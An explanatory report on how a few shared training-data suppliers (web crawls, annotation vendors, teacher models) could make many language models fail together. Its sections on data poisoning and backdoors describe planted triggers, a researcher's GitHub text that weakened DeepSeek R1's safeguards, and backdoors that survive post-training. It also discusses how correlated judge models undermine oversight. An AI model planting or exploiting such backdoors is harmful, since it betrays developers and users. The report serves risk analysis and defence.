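# Concentrated training-data suppliers as single points of failure for model safety

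## Training data, its suppliers and single points of failure

A large language model is a computer program that learns patterns from very large amounts of data and uses them to produce text and, increasingly, to carry out whole tasks. Developers write little of that data themselves. They take much of it from organisations that copy the public web, buy some from companies that recruit people to write and grade examples, and generate a growing share with other models. Any outside source of this data is a data supplier.

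Many developers use the same training-data suppliers, so a mistake in one supplier's data, or a deliberate change to it, could affect several models at once, including those of competing companies. In engineering, a single point of failure is a component whose failure can make every system that depends on it fail. For AI, the concern is safety as well as quality, because training data shapes both what a model knows and how it behaves, such as whether it refuses a dangerous request or writes secure code.

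### What goes into a model, stage by stage

Most developers publish little about their training data. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, publishes nearly all of its own, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the data sources for every stage of training the institute's model. Olmo 3 is small by commercial standards, with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) in its largest version, but its training stages follow a typical order.

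In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, across 5.9 trillion tokens. Common Crawl, a non-profit that regularly copies a large part of the public web and gives the copies away, supplies 76.1% of them. Its data contains whatever people have put online, such as recipes, forum threads and terms of service. Academic PDFs, which the institute gathered with its own crawler, make up another 13.6%, and program code from GitHub about 7%. FineMath, a smaller set of mathematical web pages, also comes from Common Crawl, so that supplier's total share is closer to 79%.

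The team began with 252.6 billion documents from the crawl. Rules about spam, length, repetition and language cut these to 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion.

Developers now often add an intermediate stage, called midtraining, that uses a smaller and more specialised body of text. The term has no standard definition, but *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training. Olmo 3's midtraining covers 100 billion tokens, and by the team's own labels more than 57 billion of these are synthetic data, meaning text that a model wrote or rewrote. One collection turns Reddit discussions into flashcards. Others contain worked reasoning from outside models, including Google's Gemini and QwQ, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model that produces such text is called the teacher, and the model that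 trains on it is called the student.

Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. It uses far less data, but this data directly affects how the model answers people. It starts with examples that pair a request with a good reply, such as a question about compound interest and a full solution. The institute assembled about 2.25 million of these examples for the reasoning version of its larger model. Most of the requests came from public collections, and two outside models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, generated most of the replies. Other developers pay people to write replies, often through an annotation vendor, a company that recruits workers to write, rank or grade examples.

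Preference rankings come next, and each records that one answer is better than another. For a question about sudden chest pain, a grader would rank a reply urging a call to emergency services above one recommending rest. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, describes a method in which people make these comparisons, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and training then pushes the main model towards answers with high predicted scores. The Olmo 3 team instead produced its rankings without comparing answers. For each of 200,000 requests, it took a reply from Qwen 3 32B, another Alibaba model, as the better answer and a reply from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B as the worse one.

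The last step is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a test scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A reinforcement-learning environment combines a simulated task with its test. It might contain a software project with a known bug and a set of checks that pass only when the bug is correctly fixed. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, describes other environments in which the model works with a search engine or a simulated user. When mechanical checks are not enough, a grader can use a rubric, a written list of criteria. A rubric for a legal memo might give one point for naming the right statute and another for stating the filing deadline. Olmo 3's training compared mathematical answers with a reference solution, ran code against test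 cases, and used the model Qwen 3 32B to score open-ended conversation.

Every step of Olmo 3's post-training used Alibaba's models, which generated example answers, supplied both halves of the preference pairs and graded chat responses. The pretraining collection for K2-Horizon includes 800 billion tokens of mathematical problems with solutions from Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, alongside text from Common Crawl. The institutes behind the two models, in Seattle and Abu Dhabi, have separate teams and different training recipes but share at least two suppliers, Alibaba and Common Crawl.

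Sharing a teacher model does not by itself mean that the two teams' models share a failure, because the teams asked the teacher different questions and filtered its answers differently. The Olmo 3 team screened its example answers for Chinese political values in the reasoning, so it evidently regarded its teachers as a possible source of unwanted content. Such a filter can still miss problems that its designers did not think to look for.

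### How a supplier can fail

A twin-engined airliner can fly on one engine. This protects the passengers as long as the engines fail for unrelated reasons, as they usually do when the cause is a worn bearing or a cracked blade. But the fuel truck is a single point of failure, because both engines burn the fuel it delivers. If that fuel is contaminated, both engines can stop on the same flight, and a third engine would not help.

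The truck can also fail to arrive, which delays the flight. Or a thief may copy the fuel company's customer records, which is a real problem for the airline but doesn't affect the engines.

A data supplier can fail through an outage, a leak or tampering. Information security has a standard term for the property that each failure damages, and *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) applies these terms to AI. An outage damages availability, which means that a system works when people need it. A leak damages confidentiality, which means that nobody has disclosed data without authority. Tampering damages integrity, which means that nobody has altered data without authority.

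An outage is the easiest failure to notice. If an annotation vendor closes or a crawl stops, developers lose time and money and look for a replacement, but models already in use don't change. A leak can seriously harm the people whose details it exposes and a developer whose methods become public, but it doesn't change trained models either. It affects model behaviour indirectly. Banerjee and Aarne point out that an attacker who can study a developer's filters can write poisoned data to get past them, so leaked details of those filters could help an attacker alter the training data.

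Altering training data may change a model's behaviour without leaving any obvious sign in the finished file. In ordinary software, developers write the instructions, and a reviewer can compare two versions line by line to find what changed. A model's behaviour is learned in training and stored in billions of numbers that nobody can read in that way. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) draws a basic division between parts of an AI system such as scripts, which an engineer can understand by reading, and trained models, which an engineer cannot. The buyer may get no warning either, since the altered data arrives on time and in the right format.

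Integrity in this sense is narrower than quality. A dataset full of errors still has integrity if nobody has tampered with it since its maker finished it. Suppliers also change their data for legitimate reasons. Cesarano and Monperrus describe a vendor that alters its cleaning procedure and a crawling service that modifies how it removes duplicates. Either change enters the developer's dataset unnoticed unless the developer recorded the state of the source when collecting the data. Provenance is the record of where data came from, who handled it and how they changed it. Without that record, a developer who finds odd behaviour in a model will struggle to trace it to a particular delivery, and the supplier's other customers will struggle to find out whether they received the same data.

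### Accidents, attacks and what survives training

Training data is often corrupted by accident. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls this passive contamination and distinguishes it from active poisoning. A grave example is LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion samples used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in it. Cesarano and Monperrus note that by then developers had derived so many other generators from the dataset that nobody could list them all.

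Synthetic data can also contain accidental patterns. When GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, wrote programming exercises for K2-Horizon, 73% of them ended with "Good luck!" The team noticed and removed the phrase, but a less conspicuous habit could recur just as regularly and remain in the data. The same team chose not to check most of its synthetic pretraining data for correctness, reasoning that a wrong answer amounts to a few bad tokens among thousands of useful ones. That reasoning seems sound for scattered errors, but weaker for a mistake that the teacher model makes consistently.

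In data poisoning, by contrast, somebody deliberately places or changes training data to alter a model's behaviour. The attacker does not need access to the model. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), the closing account of a US government research programme, explains that altering data available for training can be enough. Banerjee and Aarne cite a 2025 case in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public GitHub repositories. DeepSeek R1 was trained on the text, and users could then get round the model's safety rules. Post-training data comes mostly from private sources, so an attacker would usually need an insider to poison it. For purchased data, the insider could presumably be someone at the vendor.

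Many poisoning attacks aim to create a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. A coding model might normally write sound code but introduce a security hole when a file contains a certain phrase. The difference between accident and attack matters most for testing. Evaluators have a fair chance of finding a bias that shows up across many prompts, whatever caused it, but a backdoor can go undetected if no test includes the trigger.

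Bad data at a supplier, accidental or planted, still does not guarantee a bad model. It has to get through the developer's filters, and its effect has to outlast later training. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, measured both hurdles. They considered an attacker who posts comments on ordinary websites, simulated the comments instead of posting them, and ran the pages through the filters for Olmo 3's web data. Of the Common Crawl pages they sampled, 3.4% had comment sections. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the inserted comments, and 5.5% of what remained passed the filters:

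0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

A randomly chosen page has about a 0.13% chance of carrying a planted comment into the final data. For a comment that the attacker succeeds in posting, the chance is roughly 4%. The filters therefore remove the great majority of planted comments, though perhaps not enough of them. For comparison, Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in the same collection, about half of the 0.13% figure. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) presents evidence that an attack's success depends on the absolute number of poisoned examples rather than their percentage of the data. Citing that work, Graf and colleagues treat 250 documents as enough for a backdoor.

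The evidence is mixed on whether later training removes a bias planted in training data. Graf and colleagues trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on web text that included passages praising one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. At the highest dose, these passages supplied one token in a thousand. The largest model then gave the planted view the higher probability in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model of the same size. Fine-tuning on clean examples reduced that 19-point gap to 2.6 points, but the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the effect.

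*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) found that backdoors were much more persistent. Models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters were trained from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text with poisoned documents mixed in. The backdoors survived training on clean example answers, followed by clean preference training and clean reinforcement learning, the same sequence as Olmo 3. The two findings may well be compatible. Clean conversation can correct a general leaning towards one company, but it seldom contains a backdoor's trigger, so training on it has little chance to change what the model does when the trigger appears.

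The 2025 study on the number of poisoned samples did not test whether backdoors survive realistic post-training, and it suggested that continued clean training may eventually remove them in some settings. All these experiments used models much smaller than the leading commercial ones, so it is still uncertain how much of a pretraining defect a commercial model would retain. This uncertainty applies only to data that enters early in training. A flaw in preference rankings or in a reinforcement-learning environment enters near the end, when little clean training remains to remove it.

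## Who supplies training data and how concentrated supply is

Developers get training data from web crawls, annotation vendors and other developers' models. Crawls are the best documented, because open datasets list their sources. Vendors are private companies that mostly keep their customers' orders secret. Model outputs pass between competitors and across borders in both directions. Olmo 3 was trained on answers from Alibaba's models, and International Business Times' *China Turns To American AI To Train Its Own Models* (2026) describes Chinese developers training on the outputs of American models.

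### Web crawls

Common Crawl's founders started the project in 2007 to give researchers and small businesses the kind of web copy that only companies like Google had, according to Mozilla Foundation's *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (2024). They did not set out to supply AI companies. The archive goes back to 2008 and by early 2024 held more than 9.5 petabytes (9.5 million gigabytes). Its importance for AI became clear in 2020, when OpenAI published GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT. Common Crawl supplied more than 80% of the tokens in the dataset OpenAI assembled for GPT-3.

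Some later open datasets rely on the crawl even more heavily. Graf and colleagues put its share at 97% of the documents available in Dolma 3, the collection behind Olmo 3, and 100% of DCLM and FineWeb, two other public pretraining datasets. The 97% is compatible with Common Crawl's 76.1% share of Olmo 3's pretraining tokens because documents vary in length. A forum post and a forty-page academic PDF each count as one document, but the PDF contains far more tokens.

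Developers seldom train on raw Common Crawl data, which deliberately includes material such as hate speech so that researchers can study it. Most start from a filtered version, so those who prepare a popular one also become suppliers. Two teams that train on FineWeb, one such version, share its filtering mistakes as well as its pages. If they filter the crawl separately, they avoid sharing those mistakes but may still train on the same poisoned pages.

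OpenAI and Anthropic also run their own crawlers, GPTBot and ClaudeBot, and publish the names so that website owners can block them. That documentation does not give the share of a model's training text that came from the company's crawler or from Common Crawl. The 97% and 100% figures apply to open datasets, and nobody outside the companies can say how far they carry over to the leading commercial models. A developer with a good crawler might hardly need Common Crawl, but its crawler would still copy many of the same pages. A separate crawler therefore protects against a fault at Common Crawl better than against a fault in the web pages themselves.

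### Annotation vendors

Vendors matter most in post-training. Hovde (2025), in *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector*, estimated that each leading AI developer spent roughly $1 billion a year on vendors' services. Early vendors hired people in poorer countries for simple labelling jobs, while today's vendors recruit doctors, lawyers and engineers to write difficult tasks and the criteria for grading them.

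Surge AI and Scale AI were the largest training-data vendors in 2024. Edwin Chen started Surge in 2020 without outside investors. *Meet Edwin Chen, MIT graduate and youngest billionaire* (Nguyen, 2025) reports that Surge had revenue of $1.2 billion in 2024 and customers including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Chen says Surge works with more than a million contractors. TBPN Digest's *Bootstrapped Surge AI quietly surpassed Scale AI with $1B+ revenue* (2025) puts Scale's 2024 revenue at $870 million. Buteau's *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI* reports that Turing, another American vendor, built its data business on an existing pool of technical workers.

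The most detailed figures concern Mercor, which began in 2023 as a recruitment service for engineers and moved into training data after AI developers kept asking it to find experts. In July 2026 The Information, which had seen Mercor's financial documents, reported gross revenue of $614 million for the first half of the year, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% came from companies that make foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run. Mercor has told potential investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the newer developers Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab.

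The 91% measures how much Mercor depends on AI developers. It doesn't measure how much any developer depends on Mercor, for which only a rough upper limit can be estimated. If the whole $559 million came from the three biggest customers named, and each was still spending $1 billion a year on annotation, Mercor would have received about 37% of their combined spending. The true share is probably lower, since Mercor has other customers and the $1 billion estimate is a year old.

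Mercor expects its customer base to broaden, with less than a third of its revenue coming from foundation-model companies by 2030, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. Forecasts in fundraising material deserve some scepticism. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026), a statement by Mercor's chief executive, announced a $750 million investment that valued the company at $20 billion. Forbes estimates that each of the three founders owns about 21%, according to EconoTimes' *Mercor’s $20 Billion Valuation Lifts Each Founder’s Estimated Wealth to $4.2 Billion* (2026).

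New vendors can grow quickly. SiliconANGLE's *AI training data startup AfterQuery nabs $30M investment* (2026) reported in April 2026 that AfterQuery, then 14 months old, had annual recurring revenue above $100 million. The company says it serves "every leading AI lab", which would mean they all share a supplier, but the claim comes from an investment announcement and doesn't identify the labs.

China's training-data vendors are about six months to a year behind the American ones, according to Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (roughly, "The ferocious AI data companies", 2026). The best known is UniPat, whose founder, Li Kuan, previously trained models and prepared training data for Alibaba's Qwen. In September 2026, less than a year after its founding, UniPat was reportedly negotiating an investment of about $300 million at a $2.5 billion valuation, led by Alibaba with participation from Tencent. Chinese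 developers reportedly pay 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for one record of a user's actions in an application, and around 10,000 yuan for a complete record of a work task. They have also begun to test how much purchased datasets improve a model, and have blacklisted vendors whose data was very poor.

Because AI companies switch between vendors, any one vendor's position may not last. The Information has argued that these start-ups lack a lasting advantage. Anthropic has tried many of them. At some companies, individual teams or researchers sign their own contracts, whereas OpenAI buys through a central data team.

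### From labels to practice tasks

Vendors now sell many reinforcement-learning environments as well as labels. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, an imitation of Excel can support hundreds of tasks, such as building a table of revenue by region, while a coding environment often contains just one task.

Scale launched a dedicated environments product in early 2026, and Sacra, an investment research firm, reports that nearly half of Scale's new data-training projects involve environments. Dina (2026) reports in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that Mercor expanded in this business in July 2026 by acquiring Deeptune, a start-up that Mercor's chief executive had backed.

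This shift probably makes it easier for vendors to sell the same product to several developers. A preference ranking often compares answers from one developer's model, so it is less useful to a competitor. An imitation spreadsheet is software that a vendor can resell with few changes unless the contract forbids it. If its grader wrongly accepts totals that omit the last row, every model trained on it is rewarded for the same mistake. Developers also use environments as benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. A developer that trains and tests with the same faulty grader could see the mistake as an improvement.

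### When a customer buys into its supplier

In June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI for a stake of roughly half, valuing the company at just over $29 billion, and hired its chief executive. Meta's competitors had been sending Scale their instructions to annotators, which can reveal what a company's next model is meant to do.

OpenAI stopped using Scale for annotation, which TBPN Digest attributes to the conflict of interest. Buteau cites a Reuters report that Google, Scale's largest customer, also planned to leave, as Meta's rivals worried that their strategy and technical methods could leak. TechCrunch's *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share* says that many AI developers stopped working with Scale after the Meta deal, and that Mercor clearly benefited.

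Developers can leave a major vendor when they have a strong reason. Meta later paused its work with Mercor after a data breach. But customers who leave one shared vendor may end up sharing another. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all reported to be customers of both Surge and Mercor, so the exodus from Scale did not necessarily make the market less concentrated.

Meta's rivals were worried about confidentiality in 2025. Part-ownership by a competitor could also compromise the integrity of training data, because the owner might gain some influence over what goes into other companies' models. None of these reports alleges that Meta tried to use Scale this way. The reported investment in UniPat would create a similar arrangement in China, where Alibaba and Tencent, which both develop models, would own part of a company that sells training data.

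### Sales to Chinese developers

American vendors also sell to China, so some suppliers serve developers on both sides of the countries' AI rivalry. Forbes reported on 5 August 2026 that the six largest Chinese AI developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling companies. According to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, Forbes got the figure from two data-labelling entrepreneurs, who relied on market-size estimates by executives at Tencent and ByteDance. The figure covers a broad category of services, and EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) notes that there is no separate estimate for reinforcement-learning environments.

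Figures for individual vendors account for only part of the estimated $500 million total. Mercor got about 2% of its second-quarter revenue from Chinese developers. Its revenue for the whole half-year was $614 million, so that share was at most about $12 million for the quarter, or $49 million a year at that rate. AfterQuery has at least $50 million in recurring revenue from Chinese customers. For the estimate to be right, the rest, perhaps $400 million, would have to go to Surge, Turing and other vendors. The total is plausible, but it is an industry estimate and not a sum of known contracts.

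*Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI* (King, 2026) names Surge, Mercor, AfterQuery and Turing as vendors that reportedly work with Chinese developers. None of the four responded to requests for comment. In the same article, Republican US Representative Michael McCaul says that companies wanting US government contracts should not also help a firm that the Pentagon has designated a Chinese military company. *New Report Scrutinizes US AI Data Sales to China* (Christensen, 2026) covers another report, which describes the sales as a national security risk.

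The US Justice Department already limits transfers of Americans' bulk personal data to certain countries under an emergency-powers law. In *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, Dagher (2026) proposes a new rule under the same programme that would cover made-to-order AI data, from experts' written reasoning to reinforcement-learning environments, but not freely available datasets. Although data is easy to copy, Dagher argues that officials could watch the sales because vendors have only a handful of well-known customers, and that the restriction would raise China's costs even if some data still got through.

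People's Daily Online's *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety* (2026), a commentary from the Chinese state-run Global Times, presents the pressure on vendors to cut ties with China as a sign of American anxiety and points to the small share of one vendor's revenue that comes from China. After the founders of Scale and another vendor, Micro1, criticised Mercor's Chinese business, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, denied that the company was helping anyone copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*. Mercor does not seem to be retreating, since it plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 and is seeking more Chinese customers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

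Scale has taken the opposite position. In *Training Data Is a National Security Asset*, published on the company's website on 5 December, Fenkell (2026) says that Scale neither trains models for Chinese developers nor sells them data, and has turned down revenue as a result. Fenkell adds that two committees of the House of Representatives recommended in November that Congress examine such sales. This is the company's own account, and Scale has a commercial interest in a stricter standard because it sells to the US military and competes with the vendors under criticism.

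Policymakers in Washington are arguing about who gains from the data and have said little about whether it is sound. A ban would have mixed effects on model safety. Fewer American and Chinese models would share a vendor, so a fault at an American vendor would be less likely to affect models in both countries. But Chinese developers would presumably buy more from companies like UniPat, and might end up sharing those suppliers instead.

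### Measuring concentration

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. It is the sum of the squares of all companies' percentage shares of a market. In an invented market where four vendors have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of revenue, the index is:

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

A monopoly scores 10,000, and ten equal companies score 1,000. The US government's 2023 merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

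Nobody can calculate a reliable concentration index for training data from published figures, because the revenue reports cover different years and Mercor's is a gross figure that includes the roughly two-thirds it pays to contractors. Dagher cites one industry count in which four American firms hold more than 75% of the market. If they held exactly 75% and the rest were split among many tiny competitors, the index would be about 1,400 if the four were equal in size (4 × 18.75²) and would approach 5,600 if one of them had nearly the whole 75%. A few firms seem to dominate, but the count doesn't show whether the market is moderately concentrated or close to a monopoly.

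Even a precise index would be a poor guide to safety, because it ignores who buys from whom. In a market with four vendors of equal revenue and four developers with equal budgets, the index is 2,500 whether each developer buys everything from a different vendor or splits its budget evenly across all four. A fault at one vendor reaches one developer in the first case but can reach all four in the second. Spreading purchases protects a developer against losing a vendor and reduces the amount of data that comes from any one of them. But it also increases the number of vendors whose bad data could get in, and a few hundred poisoned documents may be enough for a backdoor.

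Revenue is also a poor measure of a supplier's influence on a model. A contract with a data start-up can be worth a few hundred thousand dollars, according to The Information. A $500,000 contract would be 0.05% of a $1 billion annual budget, yet it could pay for the examples that teach a model when to refuse a request for malicious software. A vendor with very high revenue might create little shared risk if it makes separate data for each customer. Dagher notes that buyers pay a premium for exclusive data, which would limit the overlap between customers' datasets. A revenue index would also omit Common Crawl, which gives its data away.

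A useful measure of supplier concentration would record which developers used which supplier's data, how much they used and at what stage of training, and whether other developers received the same data. Most of that is secret, sometimes even from the people doing the work. ifeng's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), an article about people who train AI systems after losing work to them, describes a Mercor contractor who never learned whose model the work was for because managers called the buyer only "the client".

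The available evidence varies by supplier. Researchers can count Common Crawl's documents in an open dataset. Mercor's revenue figures come from financial documents that reporters saw, and its customer list comes from what it told investors. Foody also writes that AI developers and other businesses draw on "the same expert network, evaluation methods, and post-training infrastructure", which is direct evidence of shared people and methods, though it comes from a sales pitch. The claim that competing developers have received the same flawed data from a vendor is an inference, because two companies on Mercor's customer list might have bought identical environments or different products, such as medical rubrics and coding tasks.

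## How a shared supplier makes failures coincide

If several developers received the same flawed data, their models could fail together. Failures are correlated when they occur together more often than they would if they were independent. A short calculation shows how strongly a shared supplier can correlate failures, but its inputs are illustrative, so the results are useful only for comparing supply arrangements.

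### A simple probability model

Suppose five developers each face a 2% chance that a mistake or an attacker corrupts their supplier's data. If each has a separate supplier and the suppliers fail independently, the expected number of developers with bad data is 5 × 0.02 = 0.1. The chance that all five have it is:

0.02⁵ = 0.0000000032

When customers share a data supplier, bad data causes trouble less often but affects all of them at once. Suppose five customers use separate suppliers, each with an independent 2% chance of supplying bad data. The expected number of customers with bad data is 0.1, the chance that at least one has it is 9.6% (1 − 0.98⁵), and the chance that all five have it is about one in 310 million. If they all use one such supplier instead, the expected number is still 0.1, but the chance that at least one has bad data falls to 2%, and the chance that all five have it rises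 to 2%.

Simultaneous failures are probably worse than the same number spread over several years. A bank that finds security holes in code from one company's model can switch to a competitor's model, unless that model's code has the same holes. Developers also use models to check other models' work, and a checker with the same defect may not detect it.

Bad data still has to get past each developer's filters and outlast later training. If the defect has a 50% chance of surviving at each developer, independently of the others, the chance that it ends up in all five models is:

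0.02 × 0.5⁵ = 0.000625

Independent processing thus cuts the risk of a complete failure from 2% to 0.0625%. It does much less to prevent partial failures. The chance that the defect gets into at least two of the five models is still 1.6%, compared with 0.1% with separate suppliers. Independence is also a strong assumption. If all five developers start from the same filtered version of a web crawl, that filter removes the defect for all of them or for none, and the chance of five defective models could be as high as 0.02 × 0.5 = 1%.

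Buying from more suppliers doesn't necessarily help. If a developer uses four, each with an independent 2% risk, and any one of them can introduce the defect, the chance of receiving it is:

1 − 0.98⁴ ≈ 0.078

The developer's chance of receiving bad data has risen from 2% to about 7.8%. If all five developers buy from the same four suppliers, the chance that all five receive bad data is the same.

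Extra suppliers do reduce the risk if the developer can check them against each other. Suppose the developer has two of the four vendors rank each pair of answers and discards any ranking on which they disagree. A false ranking then gets through only if both vendors supply it. The chance that at least two of the four are corrupt is about 0.23%, and they would also have to be corrupt in the same way. But the developer has to pay for two rankings of every pair.

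### Common-cause failure

In reliability engineering, a common-cause failure occurs when one cause makes two or more components fail. It requires a coupling factor, something the components share, such as a design or a maintenance crew, that exposes them all to the cause. Two pumps might fail in the same week because one technician fitted the wrong seal to both. When a supplier sends the same flawed data to several developers, the flaw is the cause and the supplier is the coupling factor.

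Engineers often measure this dependence with the beta factor, β. They split a component's failure rate, λ, into an independent part and a part that brings down the whole group:

λ = λ(independent) + λ(common)

β = λ(common) / λ

*Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) credits the method to Fleming and describes it as still the default in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers safety-related electronics.

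In the five-developer example, β is 0 if the developers use fully separate suppliers and 1 if they share one. If five separate vendors have just 5% of their risk in common (β = 0.05), perhaps because they hire from the same pool of contractors, the chance that all five fail together is about 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.1%, roughly 300,000 times what it would be if their risks were completely independent.

Shared causes may account for far more than 5% of language models' failures. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) applies the beta factor to groups of AI agents and warns that even agents built on different models typically share a prompt template, a source of evidence and some training data. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) estimates a beta factor of about 0.46 for AI reviewers drawn from seven vendors' models, compared with roughly 0.005 to 0.05 for diverse electronics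 in IEC 61508. The 0.46 estimate is rough because it assumes that every reviewer is certain to miss the shared faults.

Analysts can also exaggerate the danger. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has warned that uncertainties in common-cause modelling can lead to overestimates, and it wants better guidance on which components to group together.

Engineers usually guard against simultaneous failures by making redundant components different from one another. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) gives the example of the Space Shuttle. Its four primary computers ran the same software, so one design bug could affect all four, and a fifth computer ran independently written software as a backup.

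Failures can also coincide without a shared supplier. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities write the same program without communicating. The programs failed on the same inputs significantly more often than chance would predict. The programmers had no common supplier of code, but they worked from the same specification and presumably had similar training. Coinciding errors in language models are therefore weak evidence of a shared data supplier unless researchers can rule out other explanations.

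### Algorithmic monoculture

Researchers who study automated decisions use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for a related situation, where many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The name comes from farming, where one disease can destroy the harvest of a region planted with a single crop.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that monoculture can do harm even without such a shock. In the model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate left. A firm can rank the candidates itself or use a more accurate algorithm available to both. If both use the algorithm, the firm that goes second gets the algorithm's second choice, whereas its own ranking would have given it an independent judgement of who was best. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two conditions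 on how the rankings err, the algorithm can be accurate enough that each firm prefers it whatever the other does, even though the two hires would be better on average if neither firm used it.

This theorem doesn't apply directly to training data, because a developer doesn't use up a dataset by training on it. But developers may face a similar conflict of incentives. Each can have good reason to choose the best vendor, even if everyone who relies on their models would be safer with a variety of vendors.

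Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, extended the idea to systems that share only some components, such as training data. They predicted that such systems would more often fail the same people. To measure this, they divided the observed rate at which all the systems fail the same person by the rate expected if failures were independent. For example, if three lenders each wrongly reject 10% of applicants and their errors are independent, 0.1% of applicants will be wrongly rejected by all three. If the actual figure is 1%, the ratio is 10.

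They tested the prediction on 1,000 German credit records and on US census data covering 3.6 million people. For each dataset they trained several simple models on different tasks, such as predicting whether someone had a job or health insurance. The models either all learned from the same people's records or each learned from a separate sample of the same dataset. With shared records, the models generally failed more of the same people, a difference that accuracy alone would not have revealed because error rates were almost identical in the two arrangements.

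The pattern had exceptions, and the gap closed as the samples grew. Separate web crawls may therefore have limited benefit, because models trained on two very large samples of the same web can learn much the same things, even if no page appears in both.

### Shared errors across language models

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. Across 349 models and 12,032 questions on one public leaderboard, pairs did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guesses. On another leaderboard, with 71 models, the figures were 60% and 33%. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies.

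Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 stood out among the pairs, giving the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. Such close agreement strongly suggests a shared origin, but the answers alone are not enough to tell whether it was training data, a common base model or something else.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that adjusts for the agreement expected from two models' accuracy:

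κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would, and 1 means complete agreement. Goel and colleagues also found that mistakes became more alike as models became more capable. Similarity also affected grading. Acting as a judge, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B correct, compared with 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. Yet on a multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%. A developer who uses a model to screen training data may therefore miss errors that the screening model shares with the model that generated the data.

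Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine model judges. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

All nine were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1% of the test. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Correlations between pairs can also understate how often a whole group fails together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), which covers 67 models, found that they did so by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3 on open-ended tasks. On multiple-choice tests, there were almost no questions that every model got wrong. The test format affects how correlated the models appear, since the same science questions produced shared failures when models had to write an answer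 and almost none when they chose from a list.

Models' answers can resemble each other even when none is wrong. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models open-ended requests such as "Write a metaphor about time". The average similarity between different models' responses, calculated from numerical representations of their meaning, ranged from 71% to 82%. When asked for an iPhone case advertisement, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Jiang and colleagues suggested shared data pipelines or contamination from synthetic data as possible causes, but said the exact causes remained unclear.

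Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that the original comparison was too easy to pass, because answers to the same request are bound to resemble each other more than answers to unrelated requests. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to one request, 20% to 32% exceeded the 0.8 similarity threshold. The original same-request pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. Nobody can say how unusual that excess is without comparable answers from people.

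### Is shared data the cause?

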